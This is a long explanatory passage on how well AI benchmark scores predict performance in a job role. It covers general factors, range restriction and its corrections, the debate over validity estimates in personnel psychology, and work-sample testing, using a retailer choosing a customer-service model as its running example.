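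Benchmark scores behave in much the same way. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 language models. Their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values usually counted to measure a model's size.

Given this link with size, the general factor may exist mainly because large models beat small ones at everything. If so, the correlations between benchmarks may be little help in choosing between five large models. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but it wouldn't help an employer choose an editor from ten adults.

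*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this reading using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle. The average correlation between kinds of puzzle was 0.64. Two kinds that involve recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while one about sports and one about working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

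Size therefore explains some of the overlap between the puzzles, but much of it remains. Kearns argues that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size, though his own results make this less certain. When he rescaled the scores so that differences near the top and bottom of the range counted for more, he found three factors instead of one dominant one. They accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation before he added size to the analysis, and adding it hardly changed these shares. How dominant a general factor looks can therefore depend on the scale of the scores as well as on the models.

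### Do general scores predict scores on work-like tests?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid work, alongside academic ones. Zhu came closer to the buyer's question by asking whether a buyer can learn anything from the economic benchmarks that a general score doesn't already show.

Zhu used data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, keeping 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning-effort setting, and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic. GDPval consists of professional assignments, Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a system uses tools to serve simulated customers. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks in advance.

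Every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks. The second accounted for only as much as 0.91, well below the 1.57 that Zhu required to rule out chance. By this rule, there is one dominant factor, and the economic benchmarks do not form a separate one. They did so only when Zhu adjusted the scores for release date and forced the analysis to produce three factors, a number that none of the criteria supported.

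The dominant factor was also related to release date, which alone could predict about half of its variation. Zhu had expected that removing the effect of date would cut the factor's share of common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. The margin of error ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so missing the threshold by 0.1 points is little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

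Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from other information about the same configurations. The last column below gives the typical error, in standard deviations of the hidden scores.

| Basis for the prediction | Variation predicted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Plain average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
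| Three factors drawn from the other eleven | 81% | 0.43 |

A single average provides most of the predictive power. Three factors predicted slightly better with the linear methods, which had the smallest errors, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The improvement with the linear methods was larger than chance would explain. With those methods, the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the single average seems to miss something that is not specific to economic work.

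These results favour general benchmarks, but less strongly than one might conclude from the 77%. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the test did not show how well purely academic scores would have done. More importantly, Zhu used no outcomes from real deployments, so the study shows only that leaderboard scores predict other leaderboard scores. Zhu acknowledges that it remains unknown whether any of them predict performance on natural professional tasks.

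The retailer's five configurations are within two points of one another on the general benchmark, so the benchmark predicts almost the same economic score for all five. The typical error in these predictions is 0.47 standard deviations, so the actual scores could still differ considerably. Some of that error is noise that would disappear if someone ran the benchmarks again, but Zhu's data don't show how much.

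Customer service may also be less predictable than other work, though the evidence is only suggestive. In the three-factor analysis, the customer service benchmark, τ²-Bench, had the weakest link of the four economic benchmarks to their shared factor, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a loading anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78. τ²-Bench also stood apart when Zhu grouped the benchmarks by similarity.

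Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested benchmarks made for particular occupations. They had a language model play a worker in each of 43 occupations and write 50 requests that the worker might send to a chatbot. Ten models answered the requests, and an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, compared each answer with a reference model's. The researchers then checked, for each occupation, whether the ten models ranked in the same order on these requests as on GDPval's tasks.

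The average rank correlation was 0.67. If that figure held in general, about three in four pairs of models would rank in the same order on both tests. But for a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a margin of error that runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each occupation had been tested with different models, because the same ten appear in all of them. The models ranged from small, cheap ones to some of the leading ones of 2025, which makes their order easier to predict than it would be on a shortlist of close rivals.

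Wan and colleagues also asked whether general benchmarks would have done as well. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons, though not every difference was statistically significant. This is some evidence that matching a test to the occupation helps, even when a language model writes the questions. But GDPval is itself a test, so the study doesn't show how the ten models would have done in any of these jobs.

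However, when they built 143 benchmarks for separate work activities from real requests to chatbots, the models usually ranked in a similar order from one activity to the next. Of these benchmarks, 37 had a clear leader, which was gpt-oss-120b in 35 cases. This fits Prunty and colleagues' capability profiles, which also put one system first for every activity. But the judge may have favored gpt-oss-120b's writing style, and the agreement between benchmarks would then partly reflect that preference.

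The gap between models did vary by activity. Across 40 activities tested with generated requests, it was largest for instructing or advising people and smallest for keeping records and verifying things. In Schmidt and Hunter's formula, the standard deviation is therefore larger for advice, so a good choice is worth more there. Answering complaints is closer to advising than to keeping records.

### A competition between systems built on one model

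All of this compares one model with another. A model's general benchmark score cannot be used to distinguish two configurations of that model that differ only in their prompts and software.

A 2025 competition shows how much such configurations can differ and how hard they can be to tell apart. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest to build AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. Every entry had to use the same Llama 3 70B model. In the planning track, teams could change how the agent divided a job into steps. In the execution track, they could change how it carried out a fixed plan. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar types of equipment.

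Although 149 teams registered, the comparison of public and hidden scores covers only 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution, so the public ranking for execution gave no useful indication of the hidden one.

With so few entries, both correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.36 to 0.87 for the planning correlation. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, give about −0.64 to 0.45 for execution and call that result only suggestive. That range doesn't rule out a moderate positive correlation, but it makes a strong one unlikely.

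The scores were also coarse. Each scenario was worth about nine points, so one public leader's drop from 72.73 to 45.45 was a drop from 8 of 11 scenarios on the public set to 5 of 11 on the hidden set. Two other teams rose from 5 to 7. An agent with an even chance of passing each scenario would often vary by that much through luck alone. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the public execution scores failed to predict the hidden ones because 11 scenarios are too few to measure skill reliably or because skill on familiar equipment does not carry over to new equipment.

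Planning scores also fell by 11 points on average between the public and hidden scenarios. Some drop was likely even if the hidden scenarios were no harder, because the organisers used each team's best public result, which usually includes some luck. The retailer would see the same effect if it tried thirty prompts on its 100 old emails and kept the one that scored highest.

The overall ranking also depended on how the organisers calculated the final score. They combined several parts but left one on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting this would have swapped the top two teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 versions of the scoring formula, with different weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. A leaderboard that averages several tests involves similar choices, which readers rarely see.

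*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that evaluators should judge a ranking by how well it predicts results on new scenarios. It proposes three checks of increasing difficulty, using scenarios held back from the same set, scenarios of a different type, and scenarios reworded without a change in meaning. The paper calls this predictive validity, although the outcome being predicted is another test score rather than performance in a role. The checks are still useful and easy to copy. The retailer could rank its configurations on routine refunds and see whether the order holds for disputed deliveries. If it doesn't, the retailer shouldn't choose between them on a single score.

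### Experiments with real workers

The evidence closest to real work comes from two experiments that randomly assigned professionals to different AI models. Random assignment matters because workers who choose the newest model may also be the most skilled or enthusiastic.

In the first study, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks. Each translator used one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The time savings were 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones.

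Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks included revising financial reports and evaluating vendor contracts. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later a model was released. As in the earlier study, tasks also took less time with models that used more computing power, by about 6% for a tenfold increase, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

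Merali also had experts grade the quality of what the models produced alone on the analytical and writing tasks. These grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

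Merali suggests that people settle for work that seems good enough instead of getting the most from the tool. The tasks lasted under half an hour on average, and the participants used an unfamiliar chat website. People who work with the same model every day may learn to leave good drafts alone. Still, the finding shows that the value of a better model depends on what people do with its output. If the retailer's staff rewrite every draft before sending it, a stronger model may save them time without improving the replies. If the system sends its own replies, the grades for models working alone are the better guide.

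Those grades are also good evidence that general capability predicts performance. Across a wide range of models, the more capable ones did better on realistic professional tasks, as judged by people who do such work. But Merali measured capability by release date and training compute and did not report how well any benchmark score predicted the results, so neither experiment provides a validity coefficient for a benchmark. The trend is also little help in choosing between similar models. If one model had 20% more training compute than another, the trend would predict an advantage of only 0.04 points on the seven-point scale.

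For tasks that involved several steps and outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, newer models reduced the time needed by about 5% a year, compared with nearly 11% for other tasks. Merali could not distinguish the 5% reduction from zero. However, the participants had only a chat window with limited tools, and current agents can do many of these steps themselves.

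### When a general benchmark is enough

Somebody else has already paid for general benchmarks, and a leaderboard run by one operator tests every model in the same way, which a buyer could not easily do for hundreds of models. Zhu's results and Merali's both suggest that a large gap in general capability usually means a gap in useful work. A buyer who uses benchmarks to choose which models to try would therefore waste less effort on weak ones than a buyer who chooses at random.

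Benchmarks vary in quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

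Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. This matters to a buyer whose shortlisted systems have similar scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. If two systems score around 90% and their errors are independent, the gap between them must exceed about 2.6 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer's five configurations all score within 2 points of one another on the general benchmark, so their order may not reflect real differences even in what the benchmark tests.

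More questions would reduce this margin, but they would not fix a poor match with the role. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) observes that benchmark developers try to cover a skill by asking very many questions. But an ability such as mathematical reasoning can be used in endlessly many situations, and even a huge set of questions may systematically leave some of them out.

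Whether a general benchmark is enough therefore depends heavily on how far apart the candidates are. The next table shows the chance that the system with the higher benchmark score is also better in the role, for two gap sizes and three possible correlations between benchmark scores and performance in the role. The highest correlation, 0.88, corresponds to the 77% of variation that Zhu's plain average could predict. The calculation assumes bell curves throughout.

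| Correlation between benchmark and role | Scores one standard deviation apart | Scores a tenth of a standard deviation apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 51% |

When two systems have close benchmark scores, picking the higher scorer would be little better than chance, even if the benchmark predicted work in the role as well as leaderboard scores predict one another. When the scores are far apart, the benchmark is a good guide at the highest correlation and a modest one at the others. Nobody has measured which row applies to answering refund emails, or to most other roles.

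The retailer could reasonably use a general benchmark to reduce forty available models to ten, as long as it sets the cutoff low enough to keep a model that is unusually good with customers but mediocre at science questions. After that, it should treat small differences in benchmark scores as ties and spend its money on testing the configurations with its own emails. If staff will check every reply and mistakes do little harm, it could instead take the cheapest system that meets the cutoff, since finding the best of the ten might cost more than the improvement is worth.

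## Range restriction: how preselecting candidates changes a correlation

Suppose the retailer uses a general benchmark to cut forty available models to a few finalists. The benchmark will predict performance less well among the finalists than among all forty, because the finalists' scores are so close together that other differences between them matter more. This change in a correlation when it is calculated only on candidates already selected for high scores is called range restriction.

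Suppose a graph has one dot for each of the forty models, with benchmark score on the horizontal axis and the share of acceptable replies on the vertical axis. The dots form a long cloud that rises to the right, so higher scores clearly go with better replies. If the graph shows only the four models with the highest scores, the dots form a short clump, and it is hard to tell whether it slopes up at all.

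### Selection on the test itself

The size of the drop depends on how much of the spread in scores survives the cut. Let r be the correlation in the whole pool, and let k be the standard deviation of the test scores among the selected candidates divided by the standard deviation in the whole pool. If the retailer selects on the test score alone, the correlation among the selected candidates is

r_restricted = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

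Suppose r is 0.70 across the forty models, whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The four finalists' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, so k is 0.4. The numerator of the formula is then 0.28, the denominator is √0.588, or 0.767, and the correlation among the finalists is about 0.37. These figures are invented, but k is realistic, because keeping the top tenth of a bell curve gives a k of about 0.41.

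The formula follows from splitting performance into two parts, both measured in standard deviations of the whole pool. One part rises in a straight line with the test score and has a standard deviation of r. The other is scatter around that line, with a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1 − r². Selecting on test scores shrinks the first part's standard deviation to r·k but leaves the scatter unchanged. The correlation among the selected candidates is therefore r·k divided by the standard deviation of their performance, √(r²k² + 1 − r²).

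When two models are compared, the one with the higher benchmark score is the better of the two about 75% of the time if the correlation is 0.70, and about 62% of the time if it is 0.37.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that selecting directly on a test distorts correlations but not regression coefficients, the slopes that measure how much performance rises for each extra point on the test. If the share of acceptable replies has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the forty models, each extra benchmark point goes with a rise of 0.35 percentage points in that share. A finalist with a 4-point lead should therefore produce 1.4 more acceptable replies per hundred, just as it would in the full pool. Few leads among the finalists are that large, and the scatter around the line can easily outweigh them.

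The same arithmetic explains why the benchmark correlated at only 0.04 with live replies in the retailer's first trial. The five configurations scored 89 to 91 on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so k was 0.1. Even with a correlation of 0.70 across the market, the formula gives only 0.10 for those five. The trial was therefore no evidence that the benchmark is useless for choosing among models in general.

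Someone who knows k can also run the formula backwards, to estimate the correlation in the whole pool from the correlation among the selected candidates:

r = (r_restricted / k) / √(1 − r_restricted² + r_restricted² / k²)

Karl Pearson published the correction formula in 1903, though psychologists usually call it Thorndike's correction, after Robert Thorndike. With the finalists' correlation of 0.37 and a k of 0.4, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.70.

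Both formulas assume that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same at every score. Both assumptions may fail for the retailer, because no system can have more than 100% of its replies judged acceptable. If all the strongest models reach about 95%, the line flattens at the top, and the benchmark will predict even less among the finalists than the formula implies. The scatter probably narrows there too, which would raise the correlation. Four finalists are too few to show which effect is larger. With four candidates, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.92 to 0.98, and correcting for range restriction cannot make up for so small a sample.

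### Selection on something else

Often the organisation did not select on the test it now wants to evaluate. Suppose the retailer picks its four finalists by benchmark score and then gives them its email test. The email scores will also be closer together than they would have been across all forty models, but only to the extent that the two tests overlap. This is indirect range restriction. If z is the measure used for selection and x is the test under study, the spread that remains in x is

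k_x = √(1 − r_zx²(1 − k_z²))

where r_zx is the correlation between the two in the whole pool. If the benchmark and the email test correlate at 0.5, and the benchmark's own k is 0.4, then k_x is 0.89. The email scores keep 89% of their spread while the benchmark scores keep 40%.

Comparing tests only among finalists therefore understates the relative accuracy of the test that selected them. Suppose both tests correlate at 0.70 with live replies across the forty models. Among the finalists, the benchmark's correlation falls to 0.37. For the email test, the three-variable version of the formula gives (0.70 − 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.84) / √(0.79 × 0.588), or about 0.60. A retailer looking only at its finalists would conclude that the email test was much better and might drop the benchmark from the next round, when it would again have forty models to sort.

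### The dispute over correcting human validity estimates

Psychologists usually have performance data only for the people an employer hired, so they use these corrections to estimate how well a test would work on everyone who applies. The correction can be large, and it depends on k, which most studies do not report. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that their field had used values of k that were far too low, and had therefore corrected too much. They included their own earlier research and teaching in the criticism. The lower estimates of human validity in the previous section come from this paper.

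They argue that in most validity studies, researchers test current employees who were hired by some other method, so restriction on the test can only be indirect. That other method rarely correlates strongly with the test. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.50. At that correlation, hiring the top 30% on one method would leave a k of 0.90 on the other, and correcting for it would raise the validity coefficient by about a tenth.

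Earlier meta-analyses had nevertheless taken k from the few studies where it was available and applied it to all the others. In those few studies, the employer had usually hired people partly on the test itself. A European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests covered 120 studies but had values of k for only 20, which averaged about 0.62. Around 78% of its studies had tested current employees. Applying those values of k to all the studies and correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62.

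Some researchers had instead estimated k from hiring rates, assuming that the employer chose people by test score alone. This can make the estimate too low. In data from 174 American colleges, the colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a k of 0.65 if they had looked only at scores on the SAT admissions test. The actual k was about 0.83, because colleges also consider other things.

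The best-known estimate of k, 0.67, came from the psychologist John Hunter, who used data on employees who had taken the US government's General Aptitude Test Battery. He had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from many different jobs and used their spread in place of the applicants' spread. Schmidt and Hunter's famous figure of 0.51 for general mental ability relies on this estimate. But people across all jobs differ more than people who apply for the same one. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a k of 0.67 would require nearly every employer to have hired on a very similar test and to have been extremely selective. A later set of 264 studies with the same test battery gave a k of 0.94.

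When no trustworthy figure exists, they recommend no correction. This will underestimate validity if there was any restriction, but they expect the error to be small compared with the overestimate from a borrowed figure.

The critics replied that small restriction was an assumption, not a finding. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued that an overlap as high as 0.90 between the hiring method and the test is not implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Oh, Mendoza and Le added that k tends to be in the 0.90s for personality measures but in the 0.70s for cognitive ability tests, so treating it as 1 everywhere would disadvantage ability tests most. Instead of assuming no restriction, they would use the spread of applicants nationally, reduced somewhat because applicants for a single job are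 more alike.

Their clearest example of high overlap is an employer that hires on the average of an interview and an ability test, and later studies the interview alone. Because the interview is half of the average, interview scores correlate with the average at 0.71 even if they are unrelated to ability scores, and at 0.87 if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), accept this arithmetic but answer that it applies to employers who hired using the method being studied, whereas most studies of current employees examine a method the employer had not used. The two sides still disagree about how often each situation occurs in the studies, most of which did not record how the employees were hired.

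Two other critics, Ones and Viswesvaran, argued that cognitive tests show similar validity in studies of applicants and studies of current employees, which suggests similar range restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues replied that such comparisons often mix applicants hired on the test with applicants whose scores the employer never saw. A 1984 review that separated these groups found average validities of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 when it did. This fits Sackett and colleagues' account, since selecting applicants directly on the test should lower the correlation, though the three groups of studies may also have differed in other ways.

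Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of the original test reports put k at 0.77 instead of Hunter's 0.67, and adjusting for the greater variety of people across all jobs raised it to 0.86. The difference matters, though less than the argument might suggest. The revised validity estimate for general mental ability, 0.31, is not corrected for range restriction. Thorndike's formula would raise it to about 0.35 with a k of 0.86, and to about 0.44 with Hunter's 0.67.

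Some later work supports the charge of overcorrection. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute part of it to using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average validity was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after, and this time the correction included range restriction for the predictive studies. Even the revised 0.31 may therefore be too high for current jobs.

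The critics have since turned to the ranking of methods. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *the need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the 2022 list corrects some methods for range restriction but not others, so a method can rank higher because it was corrected rather than because it predicts better. They want every method treated the same way, and they want tests of how much the ranking depends on the assumptions. In August 2025, Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints have nothing to do with their rule about doubtful corrections. A month later, six of the critics published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

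Both sides would correct a coefficient when they know the spread of the applicant pool, and both think that mental ability tests predict performance. The objection about ranking seems the strongest criticism, because it holds whatever the true values of k are. An employer should be wary of choosing one method over another because of a 0.05 difference in either set of estimates.

### Which pool of AI systems?

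People who choose AI systems have some information that psychologists lack, because leaderboards publish scores for the models a buyer rejects as well as the ones it tries. The buyer can therefore calculate k, the ratio between the spread of benchmark scores in the full pool and the spread among the models it tries. Deciding which models belong in the pool is harder, since a leaderboard may list both this month's releases and models that nobody would now buy.

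The next table applies the formula to four possible pools. In every row, ten extra benchmark points go with 3.5 more acceptable replies per hundred, and the scatter around the regression line is the same.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of benchmark scores | Correlation with acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| The five on the first shortlist | 1 | 0.10 |
| The four finalists | 4 | 0.37 |
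| All forty available models | 10 | 0.70 |
| Available and outdated models together | 20 | 0.89 |

Someone advertising the benchmark could honestly report the correlation of 0.89, but the retailer would learn from it only that recent models beat old ones, which it already knew. When a study reports that a benchmark predicts real work, a buyer should check how widely the study's scores varied before applying the result to a shortlist. Adjusting for release date, as Zhu did, removes part of this effect but not the part that comes from the gap between large and small models released in the same month.

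A corrected coefficient has the same limitation, because it describes the whole pool. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls using corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice". According to Sackett and colleagues, part of his reasoning is that range restriction exists in the real world, so correcting for it leads away from that world. They answer that an employer designing a selection system wants to know how well it will work on applicants, and the people already hired are only a sample of those. Both positions make sense, but at different stages. The corrected 0.70 applies when the retailer cuts forty models to four, and the uncorrected 0.37 applies when it chooses one of the four.

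Indirect restriction is probably worse for AI systems than for people. Sackett and colleagues could treat it as minor because human selection methods rarely correlate with each other above 0.50, but Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between AI benchmarks. If the retailer keeps the top tenth of models on one benchmark, a second benchmark that correlates with it at 0.79 retains only 69% of its spread, compared with 89% at a correlation of 0.50. A second general benchmark will therefore often add little after the first cut, and the finalists' scores can differ more on a test that overlaps less with the first.

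Real shortlists are more complicated than these examples. A buyer may first drop models that cost too much, then drop those that cannot keep data in the right country, and then compare scores. According to Oh and colleagues, the usual corrections do not directly apply when candidates must clear separate minimums. The retailer could avoid much of the problem by running a randomised trial, or by widening the range of scores in its email test with one or two cheap, lower-scoring models.

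### Ceilings, noise and related models

Three other problems can also make a benchmark look useless among the best models, and each needs a different remedy.

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate strong candidates. If two configurations score 99 and 100 on a hundred routine refunds, one may still be far better at disputed deliveries, which the test doesn't cover. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models reach this point. Range restriction leaves finalists with similar scores because of how the buyer chose them, whereas a ceiling can give similar scores to candidates who differ greatly in ability. Thorndike's correction does not fix a ceiling effect, because it assumes a linear relationship between test scores and job performance, and a ceiling makes that relationship nonlinear. Harder questions do help if they test the kinds of difficulty found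 in the job.

Preselection makes measurement error, the random part of a score, matter more, because the real differences between candidates shrink while the error stays the same size. A score of 90% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points. Among forty models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, error accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Among the five on the retailer's first shortlist, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, it would account for about 90%. Repeated runs and more questions reduce this error but don't increase the real differences among the five systems.

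Noise can also hide indirect restriction if you look only at the spread of scores. In the earlier example, where an employer hired the top 30% on another method, k was 0.90 for a perfectly reliable test. Sackett and colleagues show that k would appear to be 0.93 if the test had a reliability of 0.70, because selecting on another method does not change the random part of the scores.

The last problem is that AI models are not independent candidates. Several models may come from the same developer, share training data, or be larger and smaller versions of one design. Twelve models from three families provide less information than twelve unrelated ones, and if the models in each family were nearly identical, the twelve would provide little more than three. Similarity within families makes the usual margins of error too narrow and can push the correlation in either direction, whereas range restriction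 usually pushes it towards zero. Testing more versions from the same family helps little, so a buyer who wants to know whether a benchmark predicts performance should include models from several developers.

### *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

All four problems affect a recent claim that AI models have become more specialised. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025, with 58% of the scores missing. It used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation, and called this combination G, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence. Across the 19 models with complete scores on five main benchmarks, G accounted for 90% of the variation.

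He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variation explained by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
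| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all abilities rose together in the second period because every developer took the same approach of building larger models and training them on more data. Developers then began to build different kinds of models, including ones that reason at length before answering, use tools or specialise in code. When he added a benchmark of graduate-level science, G fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He thinks this divergence is real, because a time trend can't distort the result much when models are released within six months of each other.

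Range restriction could produce the same decline without any specialisation. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that benchmark. If the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to k times its former size and the specific parts stay the same, an average correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.9k² / (0.9k² + 0.1). A k of 0.55 would lower it to 0.73, and a k of 0.29 would lower it to 0.43, the values in the table. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the range has narrowed, because it puts every set of scores on the same scale.

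Some of the paper's figures suggest that the range did narrow. Krakauer puts models on a scale of general ability from 0, for the weakest with complete scores, to 100. The second period includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58. Two of the later reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, score 100. The second period also lasted thirteen months, not six, while scores were rising quickly. Over the whole dataset, scores rose by 9 points a year on the general knowledge benchmark and by 34 on competition mathematics. Some of the 92% may therefore come from newer models beating older ones within that period. When Krakauer removed the time trend from all 19 models together, G fell from 90% to 77%.

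Ceiling effects may also have contributed. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, and Krakauer treats scores above 90% as too high to separate models. The benchmarks reached that level at different times. Once a benchmark saturates, its remaining variation is mostly noise, and its correlation with the others drops. Krakauer also found that, with G removed, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Ceiling effects are a less likely reason for this drop, because neither benchmark was close to saturated in mid-2024. But this is one of ten pairs, with seven models in each period, so chance could account for much of the drop.

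Krakauer also reads the correlations that remain after removing G as a sign of underlying specialisation. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets the stable negative ones as trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability partly at the expense of another. However, removing G this way makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. G weighted the five benchmarks nearly equally, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

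The samples are too small to decide between these explanations, and Krakauer calls most of the results descriptive. His significance test found no second dimension in any group large enough to test, and the last period, with four models, was too small to test. A better test would compare periods of equal length, use benchmarks on which no model scores above 90%, and check whether the correlations still fall when the groups of models have a similar spread of general ability.

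The 90% agreement across several years of models overstates how well one benchmark predicts another on a current shortlist, whether the leading models have specialised or are just close in ability. The buyer's next step depends on which explanation is right. If the models have specialised, a test on the retailer's own emails could reveal large differences. If they are just close in ability, the cheapest finalist may be nearly as good as the rest.

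## Work samples: testing candidates on the role's own tasks

When the finalists have similar benchmark scores, the retailer can learn more by giving each some of the actual work. A work sample is a test in which the candidate does a representative part of the job. A mechanic finds the fault in an engine, an editor corrects a page, and a configuration answers refund emails. The retailer's 100 old emails were a rough work sample, although too few of them were the kind that are most costly to mishandle.

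### Signs and samples

The usual argument for work samples comes from *Signs, Samples, and Criteria*, a 1968 article by the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell. A sign is evidence of an underlying trait. An employer who uses a reasoning test to hire clerks assumes that the test measures mental ability and that clerks with more of this ability work better. A sample is a piece of the behaviour the employer wants on the job. An employer who uses one assumes only that people will behave at work much as they did in the test. Wernimont and Campbell thought psychologists relied too heavily on signs and would predict performance better by looking for consistent behaviour.

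For the retailer, a score on graduate science questions is a sign, while a score on old refund emails comes from a sample. Samples have a particular advantage with AI systems because nobody has agreed on which abilities matter for them. The retailer doesn't need to know how a configuration handles a disputed delivery, such as whether it reasons about the courier's photograph, as long as it handles such cases correctly and keeps doing so.

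Signs and samples differ by degree. Asking a system to pick the best of four ready-made replies is less like the job than asking it to write the reply and enter the refund. Even a realistic sample becomes a sign when the work changes. Testing a configuration on last year's emails shows the retailer how it handles last year's kinds of fraud, but the retailer can only infer how it would handle a new kind.

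### How well work samples predict human performance

Psychologists long regarded work samples as one of the best predictors available. The estimate of 0.54 that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998 came from a 1984 review by John and Ronda Hunter. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005), Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland found many methodological problems in an influential 1974 review of work samples, and suspected that its data had affected the Hunters' estimate.

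When they combined all the relevant studies they could find, the average validity was only 0.26. It rose to 0.33 after they corrected for the unreliability of the performance measures, such as supervisors' ratings. The 2022 list of revised estimates uses 0.33. The estimate therefore fell from 0.54 to 0.33 mostly because the data improved, whereas the estimate for mental ability tests fell because of the dispute over range restriction.

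Several things may explain why a test that consists of the job itself has a validity of only 0.33. People usually try hard during a test and may not try as hard six months later. They also learn at work, so those who did worst on the test may catch up. Supervisors' ratings reflect other things, such as whether someone helps colleagues.

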